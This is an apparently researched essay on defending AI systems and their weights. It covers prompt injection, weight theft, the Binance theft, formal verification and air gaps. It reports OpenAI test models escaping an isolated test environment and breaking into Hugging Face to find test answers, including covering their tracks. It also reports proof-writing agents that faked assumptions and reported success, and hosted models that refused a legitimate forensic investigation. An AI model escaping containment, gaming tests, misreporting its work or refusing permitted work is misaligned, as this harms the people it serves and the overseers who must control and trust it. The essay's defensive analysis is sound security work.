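A Go program should have been easy to defend, because an attacker can only play legal moves, while someone attacking a language model can write anything. KataGo was also much further ahead of people at Go than language models were at most tasks in 2024. Its failures are a warning that great ability in ordinary use does not guarantee safety against an attacker who searches for the worst case.

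The prompt-injection results support that warning. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash do well on standard tests of ability, yet they resisted Gemini 4 Argon in at most 5% of the scenarios. Newer Gemini models resisted better than older ones, but Google also trains its models specifically to recognise prompt injections, so ability may not be the reason.

Other findings from Go may not apply to language models. KataGo lost to a program that was terrible at Go. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, attackers weaker than Gemini 4 Argon fooled it within 150 tries in no more than about 3% of scenarios when they couldn't see its reasoning, and one attacker reached 8% when it could. That is encouraging, but the Go attackers trained far more, using hundreds of days of computing on a graphics chip. A weak attacker might also beat a language model if it could train against a frozen copy for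 as long.

A language model can also be given a written warning about a new trick, while KataGo had to be trained on examples. KataGo's moves took effect at once, but the owner of an AI system can have ordinary code or a person check important actions first. An attacker who makes the model err then still has to get the mistake past a checker that doesn't share the model's weaknesses.

### Stolen weights

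Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model, retrain it, and use it to prepare attacks on the original. The thief can practise prompt injections for months without the limits and monitoring of a commercial service, and can read the model's reasoning, which companies often hide. In the Google DeepMind tests, Gemini 4 Argon resisted one weaker attacker in every scenario when its reasoning was hidden, but in only 92% when the attacker could see it. The weights also let the thief calculate which changes to a text would most affect the model's answer, though Kurakin and colleagues cite research finding that such methods work less well on larger, newer models.

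Google described cases from the second quarter of 2026 in which criminals stole companies' AI models, source code and research and threatened to publish them unless the companies paid, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Meanwhile, a Chinese state group targeted AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America.

Other criminals hold models for ransom. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, mentions ransomware that searches company networks for trained models because they are expensive to train and may have no backup. A backup solves that problem but gives thieves another copy to look for. The main defence against theft is to isolate the machines that hold the weights, which also has drawbacks.

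### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test used several of these weaknesses to break into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models and datasets. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, though Hugging Face did not know at first that the intruder was a group of OpenAI models. OpenAI (2026) said that it had reduced the models' usual refusals to measure their full hacking ability, and that the models were looking for the answers to the test, ExploitGym. OpenAI called the test environment highly isolated, but the environment had one permitted route to the outside, which the models used to get out.

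Hugging Face's software processes files that strangers upload. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in that software. According to the security company Elastic, one weakness let the agents read files on the machine, including stored secrets, and the other let them run their own code. The agents then took over the underlying machine, collected passwords and keys, and moved into several internal clusters (groups of linked machines) over a weekend.

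noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of recorded actions for each day:

| Date | Main activity | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, July 9 | Preparation outside Hugging Face | 3,779 |
| Friday, July 10 | Gathering information | 1,135 |
| Saturday, July 11 | Entering and spreading between machines | 7,677 |
| Sunday, July 12 | Exploring the internal network and source code | 3,892 |
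| Monday, July 13 | Copying data, trying to keep access, covering tracks | 1,130 |

On the Saturday, the agents averaged one action every 11 seconds. Most of the 17,613 actions failed (Fortune, 2026), but the agents could switch approaches so quickly that the failures hardly slowed them down. They worked without Hugging Face's source code, so keeping it private did not protect the company in this case.

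Hugging Face detected the break-in with a language model it uses to sort security alerts, several of which together pointed to an intruder. But the company did not cut off the agents' access until July 13, about two and a half days after they got in, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

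The security team then had to find out what the agents had done. They first sent the records to leading models that other companies host, but these refused to help. The records were full of real attack commands, and the models' safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with freely available weights, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. It went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, where such work usually takes days, and none of the stolen passwords in the records left the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a model of this kind ready before an attack. (Its business depends on open models, so it has an interest in recommending them, but the refusals were a real obstacle.)

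The attack did little damage. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that the agents opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site. If the agents had altered any of those models, everyone who then downloaded them would have received the altered versions.

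The defenders deserve only part of the credit for this. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that the company had probably caught the attack before the people behind it got involved, but there were no people behind it. The models were looking for test answers, and apparently found them before anyone stopped them. An attacker who wanted to poison models or destroy data would have had the same two and a half days to do it.

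### The theft from Binance

Three months later, on October 29, 2026, thieves used one of Binance's own AI tools to steal about $6.3 billion from the company, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it.

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) traces the theft back to June, when a Binance engineer tried to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered program. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had already learned what work the engineer and some colleagues did. In September, they invited another employee to fake job interviews and sent a coding assignment that infected the employee's work computer.

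On October 20, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' machines. One of these machines had permission to install programs on the systems that handle the exchange's funds. Nine days later, the attackers used that machine to run the program that carried out the theft. Binance has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the money.

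HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* noted that Binance did not explain what the AI tool was or how the attackers used it. The attackers may have used prompt injection, or they may have given the tool orders from an employee's account. The second method would have worked even if the tool had no flaw, because the orders would have appeared to come from a legitimate user.

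Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considered the use of the victim's own AI to be the new element in the attack. According to a summary of his comments in UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, the other steps did not require a language model and relied on familiar weaknesses, including reused passwords and overly broad permissions.

An AI tool that can act on many employees' computers gives an attacker a ready-made way to move between them. Better training may help the model detect suspicious requests, but the owner can also remove its ability to carry them out. For example, the software could require a second person to approve any change to another employee's machine. An attacker would then have to deceive that person too, or find a flaw in the code that enforces the rule.

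## Software proved free of flaws

A rule that restricts an AI agent protects its owner only if the code that enforces it is correct, and searching for flaws cannot prove that none remain. In formal verification, programmers specify exactly what a program must or must not do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program complies. This is the main alternative to isolation. The first premise of the case for the air gap is that every useful connected system has exploitable flaws, and it would no longer be true if such proofs covered everything an attacker could reach.

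### A proof about a short program

This program adds up a list of numbers:

```
total(a, len):            # a has len numbers, at positions 0 to len − 1
    sum = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len:
        sum = sum + a[i]
        i = i + 1
    return sum
```

If the program read past the end of the list, it would get whatever came next in memory, perhaps part of a password. The first step in proving that this never happens is to write a specification, a precise statement of what must hold. Here, the specification is that 0 ≤ *i* < *len* whenever the program reads `a[i]`.

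A proof has to cover lists of every length, not just the lists of 0, 1 and 1,000 numbers that a tester might try. It does this with an invariant, a fact that is true each time the program reaches the `while` line. The invariant here is 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *len*.

1. When the program first reaches the line, *i* is 0 and *len* is not negative, so the invariant holds.
2. If the program enters the loop, it has just checked that *i* < *len*. The invariant adds that 0 ≤ *i*, so the read is safe.
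3. The program then adds 1 to *i*. Since *i* was less than *len*, it is now at most *len*, and the invariant holds again.

If the programmer had typed `i <= len` by mistake, step 2 would have to derive *i* < *len* from *i* ≤ *len*, which fails when the two are equal. A proof checker, a program that accepts a step only if it follows by the fixed rules of logic, would reject the proof at that point.

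A proof is easy to check even when it is extremely hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, give the example of a proof checker that covers most of mathematics in only 300 lines of code. Because the proof can be checked, nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote it.

However, the specification covers only the reads, so a program that returned 0 without looking at the list would also meet it. A stronger specification would also require the result to equal the sum of the numbers, which engineers call functional correctness.

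### Memory-safe languages

Some programming languages give a weaker guarantee without requiring programmers to write a proof. The Rust compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory. It rejects ordinary code that might use memory after giving it up. When the compiler can't tell in advance whether a position lies inside a list, it adds a check that stops the program if the position is outside the list. If the upload program described earlier were written in Rust, the overlong title would normally make it crash. The attacker could interrupt the service but not take over the server this way.

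Rust would therefore rule out a large share of the Firefox flaws described earlier. But programmers can mark sections of Rust code as unsafe, which switches off some of the compiler's protection. The database flaw in McKinsey's Lilli was also a logic error, which Rust would not have prevented.

Rust also makes full proofs easier, because the compiler already checks most of how a program uses memory. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) used this to verify parts of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. Their tools translate the Rust code into Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. The team proved that 16,700 lines of code compute what the published standards require and never crash. The Rust code is generally faster than the C code it replaces, so verified software need not be slow.

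### The seL4 kernel

The kernel of an operating system is a good place to start proving software free of flaws, because whoever controls the kernel controls every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it does only the few jobs that need full rights, such as dividing up memory, and leaves files, networking and most device drivers to ordinary programs.

According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code when its developers finished the first proof in 2009, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. They wrote the 200,000 lines of proof by hand. By 2015, new features and further theorems had expanded the proof to around 500,000 lines. According to Lin's review of the original research, the verification took about 11 person-years, compared with 2.2 for writing the C code.

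The first proof showed that the C code always behaves as a formal model of the kernel specifies, a property called functional correctness. The seL4 project says this rules out whole classes of common errors, including buffer overflows like the one in the upload program. Later proofs covered security directly. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) summarises them as guarantees of confidentiality and integrity, which mean that a program can't read or change another program's data unless the system's access rules allow it.

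### Giving each part only the access it needs

Few people would want to prove all the software in an aircraft or a web service correct. A proved kernel reduces the need for this because it can isolate the unproved parts from one another. In seL4, a program can use a piece of memory or a device only if it holds a capability, a token that the kernel issues and no program can forge. The owner decides at the start which programs get which tokens.

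The upload program's only job is to receive a document and pass on the text, so it needs only a token for each of those two tasks. An attacker who takes it over can read that customer's document and send on false text, but can't get the backup server's password, because the program holds no token for it. This blocks the attacker's route to the model's weights. The principle of giving each program only the access it needs is called least privilege. In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein, one of seL4's developers, based a plan on this principle, hoping to get firm guarantees about systems of a million lines from a proof about a few thousand.

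DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the idea on Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter, in a programme called HACMS. Engineers rebuilt the helicopter's computer system around seL4 and other verified components. In 2015, a red team (hackers assigned to attack the system) started with access to one part of the onboard computer but failed to reach the flight controls in the six weeks they were given. Before the rebuild, such a team could have taken over the helicopter fairly easily.

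This is good evidence that separation works against capable people. It is weaker evidence that separation would work against a superintelligence, which might have found a way in during the same six weeks that the red team missed. The theorems about the kernel are better evidence for that because they cover every possible attack within their assumptions, including attacks no one has thought of.

### How AI has changed the cost

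The effort required, eleven person-years for 7,500 lines, helps explain why such proofs stayed rare. AI models first showed promise on small exercises. DafnyBench removes the hints that a checker needs from programs in the Dafny language and asks a model to put back enough of them for the program to pass. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% in a later one. Models did worse when they had to write more themselves. On a set of 157 tasks in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the best model solved 76% in Dafny but only 31% in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs.

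An exercise of this kind is far smaller than a working system, where one unproved part may hide a flaw. *Vero* (2026), which tests agents on whole collections of programs, therefore counts a success only if the agent proves every specification.

Proofs about real systems soon followed. In March 2026, Lean's chief architect described in *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) how a general-purpose AI had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the new version correct. That autumn, two MIT researchers published a proof about the entire kernel of xv6, a small operating system used in teaching, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026). They had Claude agents write the proofs.

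| System | Code covered | Proof files | Lines of proof per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 7,500 lines | 200,000 lines | 27 |
| SymCrypt (2026) | 16,700 lines | 237,000 lines | 14 |
| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 lines | 1.6 million lines | 240 |

The xv6 proof is so long partly because it covers the bytes the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It also covers the start-up code, which seL4's proof leaves out. The agents spelled out many steps that human experts would leave to automatic tools.

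The project took 102 days from the first idea. Even if both researchers worked every day, that is less than one person-year. The comparison with seL4 isn't quite fair, since seL4's developers had to invent many of their methods. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are also experts, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. But nobody had designed xv6 with a proof in mind, and the work uncovered 11 bugs in it, including some that would crash the kernel.

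Part of the xv6 theorem covers programs that nobody has proved anything about. A user can run any such program in xv6's sandbox, and the kernel's rules still hold. OpenAI's 948 Linux exploits all let a user with few rights gain the kernel's powers. If the theorem's assumptions are true, no program in xv6's sandbox can do that, whoever writes it.

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify software for encryption and secure communication at the German security company secunet. Three of the programs took a total of about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI fees. One of them took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Philipp estimates the saving at 20 to 40 times, based on that comparison alone. Most of the code has only the weaker kind of proof, which rules out errors such as reading past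 the end of a list but does not show that the results are right.

AI also makes it easier to keep proofs up to date. Changing one line of xv6 can shift addresses throughout the compiled kernel and break many proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that an agent could repair them all within several hours, so an owner who needed an urgent fix could have the proof redone the same day.

Linux is still much larger than anything on this list. The part of its kernel that OpenAI's agents searched has about 2.8 million lines. A proof would take about 40 million lines at SymCrypt's ratio and about 670 million at xv6's. A proof that long no longer sounds impossible. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about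 prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day. A second version, posted within a week, needed only 76,000 lines, so line counts are a very rough guide to difficulty.

### Proving the right thing

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in September 2026 that an AI able to prove famous theorems can also prove that a complicated program is secure. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* reported the argument and his main reservation, that somebody has to define "secure". The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in about one line of Lean once its terms are defined, and mathematicians agreed on its meaning long before anyone could prove it. Buterin warned that a definition of security can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something important.

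Philipp's project had two such failures. In a program for secure remote login, the agent swapped two items in the formula for the encryption keys. The program passed every proof because no specification covered their order, but the first encrypted message failed when the program connected to OpenSSH, the standard software for remote login. In another program, a routine always packed two bits into each number, which was correct only for the encryption scheme's smallest setting. Only tests with the larger settings exposed the error.

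A theorem can also be true but of little use. Towards the end of the xv6 project, the researchers asked an agent whether any work remained. It pointed out that the theorem about surviving a power cut assumed the machine restarted with a fresh disk, so it did not cover the files a user had saved. A design document listed the problem among many other details, but the researchers had not read to the end of the list.

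Agents sometimes cause such problems by taking shortcuts. When Philipp's agent couldn't complete a proof, it inserted commands that made the checker assume the missing facts, then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding pieces of code from the proof. One of the agents working on xv6 worked around a bug by changing the kernel and adding an unproved assumption. A checker can list every assumption behind a theorem, but a person still has to judge whether those assumptions are reasonable.

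Researchers have good ways to catch a wrong specification. Ho and colleagues wrote their specifications to follow the published standards almost line by line, ran them on official test examples, and proved facts that ought to follow from them, such as that decryption reverses encryption. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved a theorem about the whole system: if a user types a command to print "hello world", the console shows that text or one of a few listed errors. The hundreds of specifications inside the kernel then only have to be strong enough to prove this theorem. In a May essay in *Vitalik*, Buterin (2026) recommended stating the same intention in several independent ways and having a computer check that the statements agree.

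Some programs are easier to prove secure than others. *Buterin'den kriptoda yapay zeka korkusuna yanıt*, a Turkish report on the September statement, lists messaging protocols, sandboxes and cryptography as favourable cases. For a user interface, the definition of security could become as long as the code. The favourable cases are encouraging for the owner of an AI system, because the parts that protect the weights from outsiders are mostly sandboxes and cryptography.

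### Flaws outside the proof

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes an experiment on the zlib replacement in Lean that shows where flaws remain. A Claude agent was told to attack the code, after the proofs and documentation were removed so that it would not know the code was verified. Over about 19 hours the agent ran 16 fuzzers, which together tried nearly 106 million inputs, and found no memory flaw in the proved code.

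It did find two flaws elsewhere. One was in the part that opens archive files, which nobody had verified. A tiny file could be labelled as containing an enormous amount of data, and the program crashed trying to reserve memory for it. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24. If a file's stated size was the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23, like a car's mileage counter passing its highest reading. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes and could read far more data into them.

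The runtime is part of the program's trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the program to be secure. Proofs make this base smaller but never remove it. The seL4 project's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of low-level code for one type of processor, 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware among the parts that must still be trusted. Experts have reviewed the code by hand.

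seL4's proof also assumes that no device writes directly to memory in a harmful way, and its developers warn that drivers for devices with direct access need proofs of their own. This assumption matters a great deal for AI because the chips that run AI models move huge amounts of data this way and depend on large, complicated drivers. An owner can limit which areas of memory a chip may access, but the mechanism that enforces the limit then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

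The proof checker must also be trusted. Programmers have written several independent checkers for Lean, and a public site compares their results (Lean, 2026), since a disagreement reveals a bug in at least one. An attacker would need a false proof that all of them accept, and would have to get the owner to rely on it.

Buterin's essay describes much the same pattern in older failures of verified software. In one cryptographic library, the proofs did not cover a version of the code for certain ARM processors, and that version computed wrong results. The usual response is to prove more of the program. Developers used to verify only the parts they considered critical because proofs took so much work, but Buterin expects AI to make it practical to verify everything. The xv6 result supports this for small systems, but nobody has yet fully verified software as large as a commercial AI service.

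### Hardware faults and leaks

Even a complete proof is about a model of the machine, and the model may leave out things that real chips do. Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in 2018, exploits the way a processor saves time by guessing the outcome of a test and carrying out the next instructions before the test is finished. In the list program above, the processor may guess that the loop will repeat and read the memory just past the end of the list before it has finished comparing *i* with *len*. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result. But if it has already used a secret value from that memory to choose what to load next, a trace stays in its fast memory, and another program on the same machine may be able to work out the value by timing its own reads.

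The proof is still valid because, in the model, the program never read past the end. For this reason, System Knowledge's *seL4 verification* puts Spectre outside the scope of seL4's proof. seL4's developers also state that their confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing. The xv6 theorem does not guarantee that one program cannot learn another's secrets.

Rowhammer exploits memory chips instead. If a program repeatedly reads the same rows of a chip, the electrical disturbance can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Attackers have used this to change data that belonged to the kernel. A proof that the kernel never changes a value by mistake doesn't protect against this attack, because the chip changes the value.

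Most of these attacks need the attacker's program to run on the same machine, so the owner of an AI system can defend against them by keeping strangers' programs off that machine. Programmers can write cryptographic code so that its timing does not depend on the key, and Philipp's agents had to pass automatic timing tests. Memory that corrects flipped bits makes Rowhammer harder. Researchers can also improve the model, and proofs can expose errors in it. For example, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official formal description of the RISC-V processor design when a proof would not go through.

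The improved model may still be incomplete. Before 2018, few people suspected that guessing ahead could leak secrets. A superintelligence might discover another effect of this kind, and no proof based on today's models would cover it.

### Cryptography and the RSA record

Proofs about secure communication nearly always assume that some mathematical problem is hard. Buterin's essay describes a theorem about the messaging app Signal. Roughly, the theorem shows that anyone who could learn the encryption keys just by listening could solve a problem that mathematicians believe is too hard to solve. If that belief is wrong, the theorem is still true but no longer shows that the keys are safe. In October 2026, Buterin warned that AI could weaken cryptography itself, according to Ishtiaque's *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (2026).

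RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. Since 2020, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had been 829 bits long. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reported that this record was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with an AI agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 with Claude. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips and used otherwise idle machines.

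Weis concluded that many organisations with large numbers of such chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. But by the standard formula for the best published method, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes roughly 30 billion times as much computing as factoring an 896-bit one. The record is therefore a reason to replace short keys, but it does not show that RSA is failing.

A new method could change that, since nobody has proved that factoring is hard. An owner can prepare by encrypting everything with two systems that depend on unrelated problems, so an attacker would have to solve both.

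### Whether proof can bind a superintelligence

Tegmark and Omohundro make the strongest case for proving software safe. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. They add that for a machine with a finite number of states, either some sequence of inputs leads to a forbidden state or there is a proof that none does. They conclude that a superintelligent attacker may well find any such sequence, so people should rely only on systems with proofs of safety. They want hardware that won't run any program without such a proof.

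The logic is sound, but it guarantees only that a proof exists, and that proof might be far too long for anyone to find. A proof also covers the machine only as its formal model describes it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) recounts an objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a proof based on current physics could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Spectre was a small example of this problem, in which people had to revise their understanding of processors rather than physics. But Goertzel mainly doubted that anyone could prove an advanced AI would keep its original goals. Defending a well-intentioned AI against outsiders does not require that proof, only proofs about the more ordinary software around the AI.

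For that software, Tegmark and Omohundro considered it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Software proved to meet this specification would stop an exploit like the overlong title. It would not have stopped the theft from Binance, because the attackers' commands came with valid credentials and the software would have obeyed them. A better specification could require a second person to approve each change, and proved code would enforce that rule without exception. People would still be a weak point. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to be able to manipulate, bribe or blackmail them, and wanted secure hardware to take over the most dangerous decisions.

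### The neural network itself

A proof about the software around a model doesn't cover the model itself, and nobody can write a specification for what a general AI assistant should do. In the tutoring example, the specification would have to define, for any text, which words are information and which are an attacker's instructions. Researchers can prove narrow facts about small networks, such as that no slight change to a given picture alters the network's answer, but they can't prove that a model "gives good advice" because that has no mathematical definition.

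Tegmark and Omohundro found the inner workings of language models far too messy for easy verification, and expected that powerful systems with proofs would generally not be neural networks. In their plan, a network learns how to do a task, other AI tools extract what it has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, and a prover then verifies the code. They pointed out that networks are especially good at learning, but that ordinary programs might run just as efficiently once the learning is over. No one has converted a leading language model in this way, and today's best AI systems are still neural networks.

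A more practical design leaves the model among the unproved parts. Buterin expects software in general to divide into a small, secure core and a large, less reliable edge that runs in sandboxes with as few permissions as possible. In an AI system, the core would hold the keys, control who can read or change the weights, and check each action the model requests. People can specify these jobs, and the code for all of them could be small enough to prove correct.

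Such a core could prevent an outsider from copying the weights or altering them without permission, if its assumptions about hardware, cryptography and people hold. An attacker could still use text to make the model give a customer bad advice, because the core permits the model to give advice.

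## What an air gap stops and how it is crossed

An air gap, unlike a proof, can protect a computer even if nobody knows how the computer might fail. But people have to move software, data and results between that computer and the rest of the world, and attackers have repeatedly used those transfers to get in.

### What experts claim for isolation

Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, gave the most extreme version of the idea when he said that "the only truly secure system is one that is powered off", set in concrete and sealed in a lead-lined room with armed guards. *Of worms, viruses and Core War*, a column by Dewdney in Scientific American, opened with this remark. *Gene Spafford*, a collection of Spafford's sayings, dates the column to March 1989, four months after a self-copying program spread to more than 1,000 machines on the early internet.

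Spafford ended the remark with "and even then I have my doubts", so he was not promising that isolation is enough. The computer he imagined would also be useless. For his own work he used a less extreme form of isolation. A post on the website of CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue, mentions that he kept copies of sensitive files on a Mac with no network connection.

Joanna Rutkowska, a security researcher, compared isolation with the alternatives in *Three approaches to computer security* (2008). Developers can try to write software without flaws (correctness), divide a system into parts so that an attacker who controls one can't affect the rest (isolation), or make flaws hard to exploit, for instance by shuffling the layout of memory (obscurity). She doubted that anyone could guarantee correctness beyond simple programming errors, and she told Tom's Hardware in the interview *Going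 Three Levels Beyond Kernel Rootkits* that she believed in isolation. But she meant separating the programs on one computer, much as seL4 does. She also called this very tricky in practice, because someone has to decide where to divide the system and what each part may do, and the code that keeps the parts separate can have its own flaws.

In *Software compartmentalization vs. physical separation*, Rutkowska (2014) disputed that separate machines are the ideal. Two computers that exchange data over a cable or on USB drives need a lot of complicated code to receive it, and an attacker can target that code. Programs on one computer can exchange data in much simpler ways. She was developing Qubes, an operating system built on this principle, and acknowledged that her rankings of how hard each attack would be came from experience and intuition.

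Part of her case is now out of date. She wrote that nobody had publicly shown an attack on the basic mechanisms Intel processors use to separate programs, but four years later researchers disclosed Spectre, such an attack, which computers with separate processors largely avoid. Her main point still holds because an air gap is only as secure as the code that reads the data crossing it.

Schneier (2013) wrote *Air Gaps* after setting up an isolated computer to work on secret documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency. He thought an air gap should protect against outside hacking but found it harder to maintain than he had expected. He pointed out that nobody wants a computer that never exchanges files with the world, and that each exchange gives an attacker a chance. He offered ten rules for doing this safely, but added that they were probably impossible to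 enforce on anything more complicated than one computer with one user. A data centre that runs a large AI model is far more complicated.

Governments add further rules to protect their secrets. According to Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*, US intelligence agencies do their most secret work in rooms with soundproofed walls and doors that meet a standard against radio leaks. Staff need approval to keep a phone inside, and in some areas they need advance permission to copy files, even onto an approved disc. Air Chief Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, the head of the Indian Air Force, said in 2026 that India's defence networks faced a threat from insiders because their air gaps kept other attackers out.

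### How a gap hinders an attacker

An attacker can send a request to a connected server at any time, see the reply and try again. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took 17,613 actions in five days, and most of them failed. If each action had needed a drive to cross a gap, and one drive had crossed each day, the same attack would have taken 48 years. (Attackers can put many attempts on each drive, so a real attack would be much faster, but they would still learn far less from each failure.)

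A gap also reduces the number of ways into a system. A connected server may run dozens of programs that accept messages from outside, while an isolated one receives only what someone carries to it. The owner can decide in advance which files to allow, examine them on a separate machine, and convert them to a simpler format. Schneier recommended plain text, because office documents and PDF files can contain small programs.

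In *A Better Air Gap*, Spinellis (2013) replied that such files are dangerous even when they contain no programs, because the software that opens them is too complicated to be free of flaws. He proposed turning anything that can't be sent as plain text into a bitmap, a grid of coloured dots. The code that reads a bitmap is short enough for people to check carefully, and today a programmer could probably prove it correct.

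Both suggestions assume that the isolated computer doesn't act on what a document says, but a language model may do so. A prompt injection works just as well in a plain text file as in a PDF, and a model that can read images can also read an injection in a bitmap. The owner of an isolated AI system therefore has to worry about each file's meaning as well as its format, and no existing filter reliably catches hidden instructions.

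### USB drives

The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 sets of malicious software then known to target air-gapped networks. All 17 attacked Windows and used USB drives to cross the gap. ESET judged that every one came from the kind of skilled and persistent group that usually works for a state.

The most famous malware to cross an air gap is Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010. It spread on USB drives using a flaw that let it run without anyone opening a file, and looked for one type of industrial control system. Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems* reported that it destroyed many centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The people behind it, widely believed to be American and Israeli, could not steer it from outside, so they built in everything it needed to do the damage, and no data had to leave the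 plant.

Another program, agent.btz, got into US military networks in 2008 after someone plugged an infected drive into a laptop with access to US Central Command. Schneier thought it probably came from China, but a 2016 US government report attributed it to Russian groups.

Attackers who want to steal files need a way to get them out, and some also want to send new orders in. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes how a spying group called GoldenJackal did both at a South Asian embassy in Belarus, using a drive that staff carried back and forth:

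1. Someone at the embassy plugged an infected drive into an isolated computer and clicked on what looked like a folder. This installed the malware, which wrote a description of the computer onto the drive.
2. When the drive returned to a computer with internet access, malware there sent the description to the attackers, who replied with more programs.
3. When the drive went back to the isolated computer, the malware already there ran the new programs without another click.

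The attackers therefore couldn't learn anything or send a command until the embassy's staff moved the drive, which they did. Between 2022 and 2024 the group used a second, more flexible set of tools against a government organisation in the European Union. Park (2026) reported in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* that a North Korean group was using the same general method in a campaign discovered in December 2025. Its malware hid the files on a drive and replaced them with shortcuts of the same names, so a victim who tried to open a familiar document infected the next computer.

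About half of the 17 sets in ESET's review could receive orders this way. The others could only collect files chosen in advance and send them out.

Alexis Dorais-Joncas of ESET told Dark Reading that USB drives were "the one and only point of entry ever observed" for malware in air-gapped networks. But the evidence covers only malware that someone found, and several of the 17 sets had been active for years before anyone reported them. Security companies learn about new malware mainly from reports that their products send over the internet. Products on an isolated network can't send these reports, so the air gap also hides attacks from those companies. The review may therefore have missed attackers who used a method harder to detect than a USB drive.

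Experts disagree about whether to install security fixes on an isolated computer. Schneier advised not worrying much about them, because bringing in new code is generally riskier than leaving old flaws unfixed. Dorais-Joncas warned in a statement from ESET that isolation doesn't stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems. His company's review supports this, since more than three quarters of the malware it examined relied on shortcut files or on a Windows feature that automatically runs programs from a newly connected drive. Microsoft had fixed more than ten critical flaws in the handling of shortcuts within a decade. Which advice is better depends on whether the attacker is more likely to exploit known flaws, which fixes would close, or to tamper with the fixes themselves.

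### Suppliers and insiders

An attacker can begin by breaking into an organisation that the target trusts. The security company Trend Micro tracked a group called Tropic Trooper, which knew that military networks often had strong protection, such as a separate machine for checking USB drives. The group broke into a military hospital first and moved from there to the military's isolated network.

The drives themselves can come from an attacker. Schneier considered a USB stick from a shop safer than one from a stranger, but that depends on the shop. Drudge Retort's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives*, a repost of a news story, quotes Henkel, a junior serviceman at the time. He recalled that Air Force staff in places like Kabul bought drives from local vendors and used them on both classified and ordinary computers, and that enemies noticed and began supplying the vendors with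 infected drives. This is one person's recollection, though it fits what happened with agent.btz.

Software is harder to check than a drive. *1997 Congressional Hearings* (1997) describes a demonstration by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the UNIX operating system. Thompson wanted a secret password that would let him into any account. A colleague could have noticed it in the login program's source code, so he changed the compiler to add the password whenever it compiled that program. His colleagues could then read every line of the login program's source code and find nothing wrong.

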